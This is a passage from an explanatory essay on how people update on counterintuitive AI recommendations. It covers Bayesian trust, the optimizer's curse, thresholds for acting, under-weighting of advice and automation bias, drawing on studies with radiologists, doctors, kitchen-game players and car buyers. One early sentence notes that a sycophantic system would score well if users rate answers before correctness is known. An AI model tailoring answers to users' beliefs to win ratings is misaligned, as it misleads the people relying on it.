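Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people think less of a source when it makes an unexpected claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued that if readers judge a newspaper's quality partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe, it can gain a reputation for quality by slanting its reports towards those beliefs. An AI developer faces a similar temptation if users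 rate a system's answers before anyone knows which were right, because a sycophantic system would score well.

A team reasons in a circle when it counts the same surprise twice. The engineers lowered their trust to 29% because the claim seemed implausible. If they then judged the claim again with that lower trust, they would get about 9% instead of 32%. A few more rounds would bring them back almost to 5%, though they had learned nothing new. Each report should change their trust and their belief in the claim only once, with both changes calculated from the starting values.

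A less obvious version occurs when many judgments rest on one false assumption. Suppose the plant's main pressure gauge reads too high, and nobody suspects it. Over a month, the system gives five recommendations, each of which can be right only if the gauge is wrong. The engineers consider each one separately, give it a 5% chance of being right, and divide their odds that the system is reliable by ten. By the third recommendation, they ignore the system almost completely.

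But a faulty gauge would make all five recommendations right, so the engineers should count the unlikelihood of that fault only once. After that, each further recommendation that fits the same explanation doubles the odds that the system is reliable, because a coin-flipping system would make it only half the time.

| Recommendations that contradict the gauge | Chance the system is reliable, judging each separately | Chance the system is reliable, judging them together |
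|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 62% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 86% |

After five recommendations, engineers who judge them together should be about 87% sure that the gauge is wrong. If they judge each one separately, they count the system's consistency against it even though the system is correct, and they become less likely to correct their false assumption about the gauge than when they started.

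The last column treats an unreliable system's answers as independent coin flips, which is unrealistic. A system that learned from confounded data can make the same mistake five times in a row, as the pneumonia model would have with every asthma patient. In that case, five recommendations provide no more evidence than one, and trust should stay at 29%. The engineers cannot tell which situation they are in by comparing the system's answers with their own beliefs.

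Checking the system's answers against known outcomes can raise the team's trust in it. Suppose the engineers' trust is 29% after one surprising claim. They then ask the system four other yes-or-no questions, verify the answers independently, and find that all four are right. In the coin-flip model, each correct answer doubles the odds that the system is reliable, so trust rises to 86% and belief in the surprising claim rises from 32% to 87%. The four questions should be as hard as the disputed one and of the same type, since a system that is dependable on routine questions can be useless on strange ones.

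### The optimizer's curse

So far, the recommendation has been either true or false. Many AI systems instead estimate the value of a large number of options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is likely to be too high, even if the system doesn't tend to overestimate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose ten suppliers would each save a company exactly $100,000 a year. A system estimates each saving with a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the company picks the supplier with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about $115,400. The company should therefore expect to save about $15,400 less than estimated. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favors errors on the high side,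 even though the errors average zero across all ten suppliers.

The bias grows with the number of options. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, puts it at about 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options and about 2 for thirty. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected a simulation error in their figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 they first reported, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

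Counterintuitive recommendations are especially prone to this. A system usually has fewer records about unfamiliar options, so its estimates for them are noisier and more likely to rank first by chance.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the commenter labeled each one with 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins, five fewer than in the box marked 50.

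Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to use Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. In the simplest case,

corrected value = *μ* + *w*(*v* − *μ*), with *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²),

where *v* is the estimate, *μ* is the average value of such options, *τ* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. If the true values vary as much as the noise does, *w* is one half, and the team should believe half of any apparent advantage over the average. For the ten identical suppliers, *τ* is zero, so the whole advantage disappears.

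People rarely know *τ* in advance, and several readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the remedy depends on it. The estimates themselves often provide a rough value. The nine uncertain labels average 48.6, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, leaving only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So *w* is about 0.07, and the corrected value of the box marked 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or 49.4. That is less than 50, so the correction selects the right box without anyone opening one. Statisticians use a fuller version of this idea, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help determine how far each estimate should move. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both took this approach.

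The correction doesn't always change the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options are of the same kind, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the team should expect less from it. That lower expectation matters when the alternative is the team's own plan, whose value it knows from experience. A new supplier with estimated savings of $115,400 may well save less than the present one, which saves $108,000. To make the correction, the team has to know how many options the system compared and how uncertain each estimate was, and a recommendation that shows only the top option leaves out both.

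### The threshold for acting

A probability alone doesn't tell the team what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the proposal is right, *G* the gain if it is right and *L* the loss if it is wrong, both compared with what the team would otherwise have done. Acting on the proposal gains *pG* and loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the team should act only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50% and the team should go with whatever is more likely, but otherwise that rule can be badly wrong.

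Suppose that, after all the corrections above, the engineers at the plant think it 81% likely that the sensor is faulty and the pressure is normal. The AI recommends ignoring the alarm and keeping the tank in use. If the sensor is faulty, avoiding a needless stoppage saves $20,000. If the pressure really is high, the tank will fail and cost $480,000. The engineers' confidence falls short of the threshold of 480,000/500,000, or 96%, so they should refuse, even though they agree that the AI is probably right. On average, following the recommendation would gain them $16,200 and lose them $91,200. If the sensor later turns out to have been faulty, that would not show that refusing was a mistake.

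The same belief can justify a different action. Suppose the AI also recommends replacing the sensor at the next routine stop. This wastes $300 if the sensor works and saves $2,700 in future false alarms if it doesn't. Replacement is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 10%, so the engineers should replace the sensor even if they think it is only 32% likely to be faulty. A team that considers only whether it believes the AI will tend to accept both recommendations or reject both.

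The optimizer's curse also affects the threshold, because *G* is often the system's own estimate for the option it ranked highest. If a proposal has an estimated gain of $10,000 and a possible loss of $10,000, the threshold is 50%, and a team that is 60% confident should accept it. If half of the estimated gain is probably overestimation, *G* is $5,000, the threshold rises to 67%, and the team should decline.

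Some losses, such as an injury if the tank bursts, are hard to put in dollars. The engineers can still work out how large the loss would have to be for them to refuse. At 81% confidence and a gain of $20,000, the threshold is about $85,000, and they don't need a precise value for an injury to see that a burst tank would be a larger loss. The formula also assumes that they must accept or refuse at once. If a second gauge could show within minutes whether the pressure is real, they should read it first. A later section works out how much such a test is worth.

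## Why people reject sound recommendations that contradict them

Bayes' rule shows how far a surprising recommendation should change someone's mind, but few people calculate it. Most people instead compare the advice with what they already think, and they often stay too close to their own view. Dislike of computers is part of the reason, but people also reject good advice because it contradicts their experience, they think they see a mistake in it, or a first attempt to follow it goes badly.

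### How far people move towards advice

The weight on advice, introduced earlier as the share of the distance to the advice that someone moves, has a simple formula:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 200 coats next month, an AI predicts 300, and she orders 230. She has moved 30 coats toward a prediction that was 100 higher than hers, so her weight on advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she ignored the AI and 1 if she ordered 300. Experimenters usually express the use of advice as this kind of percentage, according to *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015).

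The best weight depends on how accurate the manager is relative to the AI. If their errors are independent and average zero, with standard deviations *h* for her and *a* for the AI, the weight that minimises her expected squared error is *h*² / (*h*² + *a*²). If they are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5. If her errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the weight is 0.8, and she should have ordered 280 coats.

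People tend to give advice less weight than they should, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. For example, a manager who expects 200 sales knows all her reasons for that forecast but sees only the AI's number.

People often discount advice more heavily the more they disagree with it. *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which people ignored advice far from their own judgment, even when following it would have improved their results. If the manager's own estimate is 200 coats and the AI predicts 220, she might order 210, giving the prediction a weight of 0.5. If it predicts 600, she might order 240, a weight of only 0.1, although she has added more coats to her order. Some of this caution is sensible because a prediction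 of 600 may be a mistake. But a team that discounts all distant advice will reject the recommendations that would have changed its plans most.

In other studies, people have moved towards advice that contradicted them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong initial disagreement. In the paper's own experiment, 240 people ranked three comparably good pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. Those who started farther from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they thought its advice was less correct. This is partly because someone who already agreed with the AI could not move any closer. The task also had no right answer, so people had little reason to insist on their original ranking.

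The experiment with photographs of faces provides stronger contrary evidence. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 US residents 160 faces each. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's opinion, and estimated it again. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief near 0% or 100%, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a confident belief.

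Bayes' rule with a fixed accuracy gives a different pattern. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who starts at 50% should move 30 points and someone who starts at 5% only about 12. Kovach and colleagues found a better fit to the averages with a model in which a person moves part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with the recommendation. Someone at 5% who hears "more likely over 21" is 45 points short of agreeing, someone at 40% is 10 points short, and someone at 70% already agrees and doesn't move.

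People are not very attached to a guess about a stranger's age, and a confident guess from a photograph may need a large correction. They seem to resist advice longer when they have a specific reason, from experience, to think it is wrong.

### The slow worker who should cook

Bastani and colleagues designed a kitchen game in which the best recommendation contradicted something players had just learned (*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, *Management Science*). The player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who must chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef cooks quickly but plates slowly, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. Players discover these speeds only by assigning tasks, and they earn a bonus for finishing quickly.

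In the easier version, 1,317 online workers played three rounds with the full staff. In the harder version, another 1,011 played two such rounds, after which the chef left and they played four more with only the sous-chef and the server. The researchers told them that the best strategy had changed and randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

| Group | Tip after the chef left | Source of the tip |
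|---|---|---|
| No tip | None | None |
| Human tip | "Server should cook once" | The tip that earlier players most often chose from a list |
| Algorithm's tip | "Server should cook twice" | The rule that a program expected to improve results most |
| Simple program's tip | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | A program that copied frequent moves from optimal play |

Players did not know where their tip came from, so dislike of algorithms cannot explain how they responded.

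The server should cook twice because cooking is the bottleneck. One player reported that the server needed 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef 8. If the sous-chef cooked all four burgers, the cooking alone would take 32 steps. If the server cooked two, the sous-chef would cook for only 16 steps and have time to plate. But the players had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server away from the stove, which was correct while the chef was there.

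The best possible result without the chef was 34 steps. In the last round, players with the algorithm's tip averaged 37.1 steps, significantly fewer than any other group. Of these players, 19% reached 34 steps, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to do as well as players with the algorithm's tip did in their first. The simple program's tip described part of the optimal strategy, but players who received it did worse than players without a tip, probably because it concerned the end of the game, when little could still change.

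The tip made less difference in the easier version, where the algorithm advised that the chef should never plate. Players who received it averaged 22.5 steps in the last round, against an optimum of 20. Of these players, 35% played optimally, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

Lee and Sinchaisri report in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that most players in the harder version of the game at first rejected the best tip, which came from an algorithm. The share who followed it rose from 24% to 48% over the four rounds, while 83% to 88% followed the human tip, which was to have the server cook once. The human tip's popularity is little evidence of its value, because players given no tip did this about as often.

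Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of the 247 players who received the algorithm's tip and matched them with what each player did. One wrote, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive since they're slow." In each of the first two rounds without the chef, this player had the server cook once and needed 38 steps. In the last two rounds, the server cooked twice and the player finished in 34. Another player followed the tip immediately, took 41 steps, decided it was bad advice and finished every later round in 38.

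The second player had tried the tip only once, which was a poor test. Having the server cook twice helps only if the player also rearranges the chopping and plating, and few people will manage that the first time. In one of the rounds in which the server cooked twice, a third player needed 48 steps and complained about losing the bonus.

In a follow-up with 60 new players, Lee and Sinchaisri asked before each round whether the player intended to follow the tip. Afterwards, 65% agreed that the tip had felt counterintuitive, 57% that following it had led to bad results, and 47% that it had been hard to put into practice. Starting in the second round without the chef, players who agreed with any of these statements were less likely to intend to follow the tip. But players' intentions did not predict their actions until the last two rounds, so some probably wanted to follow the tip and could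 not work out how. About half of the players who had first thought the tip was flawed still said it had given them ideas they would not have had otherwise.

Lee and Sinchaisri also point out that a player who used the obvious strategy perfectly, with the server cooking only once, could finish in 35 steps, within one step of the optimum. On average, players who stayed with that strategy did not do that well, and the group given the human tip was significantly slower than the group given the algorithm's tip.

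### When people think they can see the mistake

The kitchen players received no reasons for their tips. At Tapestry, the fashion group mentioned earlier, people were less likely to accept a surprising recommendation when they could see how the system reached it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that recommended how many products to send to each store.

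Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two algorithms that gave employees recommendations. One was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which employees could easily understand. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays, and employees could not follow how it worked. Each algorithm supported half of the decisions, and both contradicted the employees' initial judgments. The two performed about equally well, but employees accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often.

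To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They concluded that one cause was "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject an understandable algorithm's recommendation because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. Suppose a store sold 20, 20 and 10 bags in the last three weeks, and the algorithm weights those weeks at 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends sending 15 bags. The employee sees that the last week lowered the number, remembers that it rained, and sends 20. She may be right about the rain, but she could find a similar explanation for almost any number she disliked. The formula helps her do this by showing which week lowered the recommendation, which the opaque model doesn't show.

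Brown reports that when employees overruled the understandable algorithm, stores ran out of products more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue.

Respected colleagues also mattered. Employees knew that their peers had helped develop and test the opaque model, and when they were unsure, they trusted the judgment of people with the same experience. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". It also makes the result harder to interpret, because the opaque model had both hidden workings and colleagues' support. The researchers credit the combination, so a company that merely hid how its model worked might not get the same acceptance. (Whether explanations help people catch an AI's real errors is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

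### Advice that looks like a loss or a whim

People also judge a recommendation by what they would have to give up to follow it. Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues studied this with an imaginary rental business in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts who knew that similar homes had rented for $110 to $170. Each student set a price, and a human or AI adviser then recommended raising or lowering it. Every recommendation would have increased the student's expected revenue.

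Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their price. Suppose a home has a 60% chance of renting at $150 and an 80% chance at $130. Expected revenue is $90 at $150 and $104 at $130, so the host should accept the cut. But the $20 reduction is easier to notice than the better chance of finding a guest. The researchers attribute the result partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

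The students accepted advice from the AI somewhat more often than advice from a human, even when the advice was to lower their price. Only half asked for an explanation, although it was free, and they asked the AI less often than the human. Many who did ask kept their original price. Real hosts might be more stubborn than these students, since people tend to overvalue what they own.

An adviser that keeps suggesting unfamiliar options can also lose people's confidence. Bao and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly among ten boxes whose average rewards they didn't know. Some received advice from an algorithm that often suggested boxes they had rarely tried, and others from one that mostly recommended the best box so far. Both kinds of advice improved people's choices, but people were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did, possibly because they took its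 consistency as a sign of expertise. They were not more willing to follow advice that was similar to their own choices.

A reaction optimiser that proposes a strange experiment to learn something may seem less competent than one that repeats last week's best conditions. Chemists who know that the proposal is a deliberate gamble have less reason to think so.

### Too little trust in the AI or too much in oneself

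A general aversion to AI explains some rejections. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans when they thought it was more capable and the decision did not need to be tailored to them. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans, which may be why patients often want a human doctor even when an AI is more accurate. But people willing to consult an AI can still give its advice too much or too little weight.

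In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five highly experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the participants' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

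The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight when combining them with what they already knew, which the researchers call automation neglect. Suppose an AI's finding should multiply a radiologist's odds by 9. If she starts at 50%, she should end at 90%, but if she underweights the finding and multiplies her odds by only 3, she ends at 75%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If a harmless shadow looks like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two opinions based on different tests. The researchers call this mistake signal dependence neglect. In their model, people who only underweight the AI's prediction still do better with it than without it, but people who ignore the overlap can do worse.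 In the experiment, the AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not solve the problem.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a different reason why people underweight AI advice. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had adopted its answer. The researchers estimated that participants gave the AI's predictions roughly the right weight but relied far too much on their own impressions.

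The disagreement between these studies affects the remedy. A record of the AI's accuracy should help people who underrate the AI, but people who overrate themselves also need a record of their own mistakes. The studies may disagree because one tested trained professionals and the other tested amateurs. Kovach and colleagues gave half of their participants details of the AI's accuracy, and both halves showed the same overall pattern of updating.

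### The same weight for every case

Even people who give advice a sensible weight on average can apply it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to use "naïve advice weighting", which means they average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weight every time, whether or not they know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

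Suppose an algorithm predicts that each of two shops will sell 100 umbrellas, and the manager expects 140 at each. She has only a hunch about the first shop, but she knows that a festival is about to open next door to the second, which the algorithm's data do not include. She gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 at each shop and orders 120 umbrellas for each. If the hunch is worthless and she is right about the festival, the shops sell 100 and 140, so both orders are wrong by 20. She should have given the algorithm a weight of 1 at the first shop and 0 at the second. Those weights also average 0.5, so a study that reported only averages would show the same result for her as for someone who got both orders exactly right.

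Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants gave the algorithm's predictions the same weight whether or not they had something useful to add, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They relied on the algorithm too little when they had nothing useful to add and too much when they did.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which information the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's number only for their private information, and error fell by 34%. Following this advice, the umbrella manager would order 100 for the first shop and 100 plus the expected effect of the festival for the second. This works well only if the algorithm makes good use of its information. If its data are confounded,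 its number may be a bad starting point.

### When rejection is reasonable

A team has good reason to reject a recommendation when it knows a specific fact, such as the festival, that the AI lacks and that would change the answer. As the earlier calculations show, it also has good reason when the AI has a poor record in similar disagreements or when the possible loss is much larger than the gain.

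The effort of learning to use good advice can also outweigh the benefit. Suppose a kitchen player reliably finishes in 38 steps and expects to need 41 when first trying a new tip. After that, the player will either master the tip and finish in 34 steps or go back to the old strategy. With four rounds left, trying the tip adds 3 steps at first and could save 12 later, so it is worthwhile if the chance of mastering it is above 25%. With two rounds left, the chance must be above 75%, and in the final round there is no point in trying.

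If a recommendation seems strange, that is a reason to check it, but a poor reason to reject it unchecked. The same is true of a story that explains away the AI's number, unless it contains a verifiable fact. Experience is better evidence if it comes from conditions that still apply. The kitchen players had good reason to think the server should not cook, but they had learned this while the chef was still there.

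## Why people accept recommendations they should reject

People can follow a bad suggestion even when the evidence against it is right in front of them, unlike the kitchen players, who trusted their own experience too much to follow a good tip. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the product didn't exist and the researchers had simulated its output. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

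| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this gap probably exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to ordinary practice, where an AI system may err less often. Still, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, although they could see the images themselves.

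### How checking stops

Automation bias can affect even people who know that the machine makes mistakes. Suppose a clerk checks for fraud by reading each invoice and comparing its bank account with the one in the contract. Her company then installs a program that marks suspicious invoices in red. She starts to look at the mark first, since that is quicker and the program is usually right. Because the mark seems to sum up the invoice, reading the invoice as well feels like doing the work twice, so she stops comparing the accounts.

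She can then make two kinds of error. She makes what researchers call an error of commission if she acts on a wrong output, such as by blocking payment to an honest supplier because the program flagged the invoice, without opening the contract. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the program didn't flag it, such as by paying a fraudulent invoice.

The distinction comes from aviation research. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right. Some participants followed the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it, and some missed events it failed to announce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes their conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic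 information". It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

A strange recommendation can lead to both errors at once. Suppose an AI recommends moving a company's warehouse to another town but doesn't mention the risk of flooding there. The managers may spend their whole meeting on whether the move would save money. If they approve it, they may be wrong about the savings, and they may also have missed the flood risk because the AI left it out.

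People are more likely to stop checking an AI's recommendations when checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with its errors more often. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment of their own to compare it with.

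Surprise usually makes people look again, so they should be less likely to accept a bad recommendation when it is counterintuitive. But people who have just been proved wrong may react differently.

### When people have just been wrong

Di Prisco and Dello Russo studied this with number puzzles. In their first experiment, 193 employed graduates solved four puzzles online. The first two taught them that the numbers in a sequence always rise. After the third, the researchers told half of the participants they were right and the other half they were wrong, regardless of their answers. The fourth puzzle was to fill the gaps in 4, 12, \_\_, 28, \_\_. An easy answer is 20 and 36, which adds 8 each time.

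Half of the participants could click a button to see an AI's suggestion for the fourth puzzle. The researchers said the AI had been right 70% of the time in earlier tests. The AI suggested 40 and 36, so the sequence rose to 40 and then fell to 28, which broke the rule participants had learned. Nobody who worked without the AI came up with this answer. Participants expected to lose half their bonus for a correct answer they could not explain, so copying the AI blindly could cost them money.

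The published totals and odds ratios imply the following counts for the 93 people who saw the suggestion.

| Response to the AI's suggestion | After hearing they were wrong (52 people) | After hearing they were right (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and could not explain it | 18 (35%) | 6 (15%) |
| Accepted it and could explain it | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Rejected it after trying to explain it | 23 (44%) | 12 (29%) |
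| Rejected it without much thought | 9 (17%) | 22 (54%) |

People who had just failed accepted the suggestion about twice as often as people who had not, and most of those who accepted it did so blindly. The odds of acceptance were three times as high after a failure, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.1. The experiment left out 39 people who could have seen the suggestion but never clicked, so it covers only people curious enough to look.

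Failure also had a good effect, because far fewer people dismissed the suggestion without considering it. To find out what they did instead, di Prisco and Dello Russo had 50 management students solve the same puzzles while thinking aloud. Students who had been told they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for the others.

Eleven students accepted the answer. Seven of them spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never looked for a solution of their own. Two of the seven found an explanation, and the other five accepted the answer without one. The researchers call this switch from solving the problem to explaining the AI's answer "problematization pivoting". One student recalled, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution."

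In the first two experiments, the AI's suggestion fit a possible pattern, so accepting it was not necessarily a mistake. The third experiment therefore included a suggestion that fit no possible pattern. All 163 participants were told that their third answer was wrong and then received one of four treatments. An answer to the fourth puzzle counted as correct if it fit any possible pattern.

| Suggestion for the fourth puzzle | Correct answers |
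|---|---|
| None | 89.7% |
| 16 and 44 (a rising pattern) | 90% |
| 40 and 36 (a pattern that breaks the rule) | 100% |
| 48 and 36 (no pattern) | 65% |

Only the group given the impossible suggestion did significantly worse than the group given no suggestion. Its members also took longer, averaging 118 seconds compared with 75. Everyone in this experiment had just failed, so it cannot show how much less the same suggestion would have harmed people who were still confident.

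These results matter most for assumption-challenging recommendations, because a team often takes such a recommendation seriously only after something it believed has turned out to be false. Suppose a company makes a folding chair for campers, hardly any campers buy it, and an AI recommends selling it only to hospitals. A month earlier, the managers would have dismissed the idea. Now they no longer trust their understanding of their customers, so they have little to test the idea against. They list reasons why hospitals might want folding chairs and feel that they are checking the recommendation, when they are only collecting arguments for it.

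The team is right to take the AI more seriously than before. By the earlier calculations, a team with good reason to be less confident should move further towards advice that contradicts it. But the failure shows only that something in the team's old view was wrong, not that the AI's replacement is right. The team might learn more by asking what else could explain the poor sales, such as too high a price. In the puzzle experiments, participants doubted the old rule because of a single false report, even though the rule still solved the fourth puzzle.

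### Planted errors and trained doctors

People follow wrong recommendations from AI systems even when they know that these systems make mistakes. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources.

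Half of the doctors received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the cases came in random order, and the errors were subtle but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group used it.

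Three doctors then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They considered the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of their cases. The second group did so in 76.1% of all their cases, including those with sound advice.

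The unadjusted 11.6-point gap in scores is an average that includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they occurred, they lowered them by about 23 points.

The doctors who received flawed advice were chosen at random, so the errors very likely caused their lower scores. It is less clear how much of the loss came from over-reliance, because the trial had no group working without AI. Some of the gap may exist because the flawed advice replaced good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so bad advice can do harm beyond the absence of good advice.

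The trial is evidence that training and freedom to ignore the AI are not enough to make doctors catch its errors. It can't show whether the training helped, because all 44 doctors had taken the course. It is also a poor guide to how many patients would come to harm, because it was small, took place in one country and used fictitious cases. The doctors had about 12 minutes a case and could not examine anyone or wait for a test result. The AI made an error in half of the cases, which doesn't represent how often current systems fail. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard, which a later section covers.

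### Agreement as false reassurance

When a doctor doubts an AI's diagnosis, a second opinion that supports it will make her more confident. How much more confident she should be depends on whether the two opinions could share the same mistake. Suppose a team gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, and an AI that is right 75% of the time on such yes-or-no questions supports it. That support triples the odds, which raises the probability to 50%. If a second system with the same accuracy but independent errors also supports the claim, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 75%. If the second system always makes the same mistakes as the first, its agreement adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%.

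*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people treat agreement as evidence when it carries no information. The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers. An AI also gave a verdict on every car.

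The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which judged each car three times: once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. Half of the participants saw only the overall verdict, based on both. The other half also saw the two partial verdicts. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement between them did not indicate whether the AI was right.

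| | Followed the AI when it was right | Rejected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial verdicts agree** | | |
| Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| **Partial verdicts disagree** | | |
| Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the partial verdicts agreed, they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and they caught a third fewer of its errors. Seeing disagreement made almost no difference. The researchers had expected people to treat it as a warning, but the display didn't explain what disagreement meant, and participants never learned which of their answers were correct. The figures for wrong verdicts come from only eight cars where the partial verdicts agreed and eight where they didn't, so other cars might give somewhat different results.

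Seeing the agreement still improved people's decisions on those cars, from about 62% correct to 66%, because following an AI more often helps when it is usually right. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the benefit would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell to about 58%, and below that the display would make decisions worse. A company that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that the display helps its staff and not notice that they miss more of the AI's mistakes when they use it.

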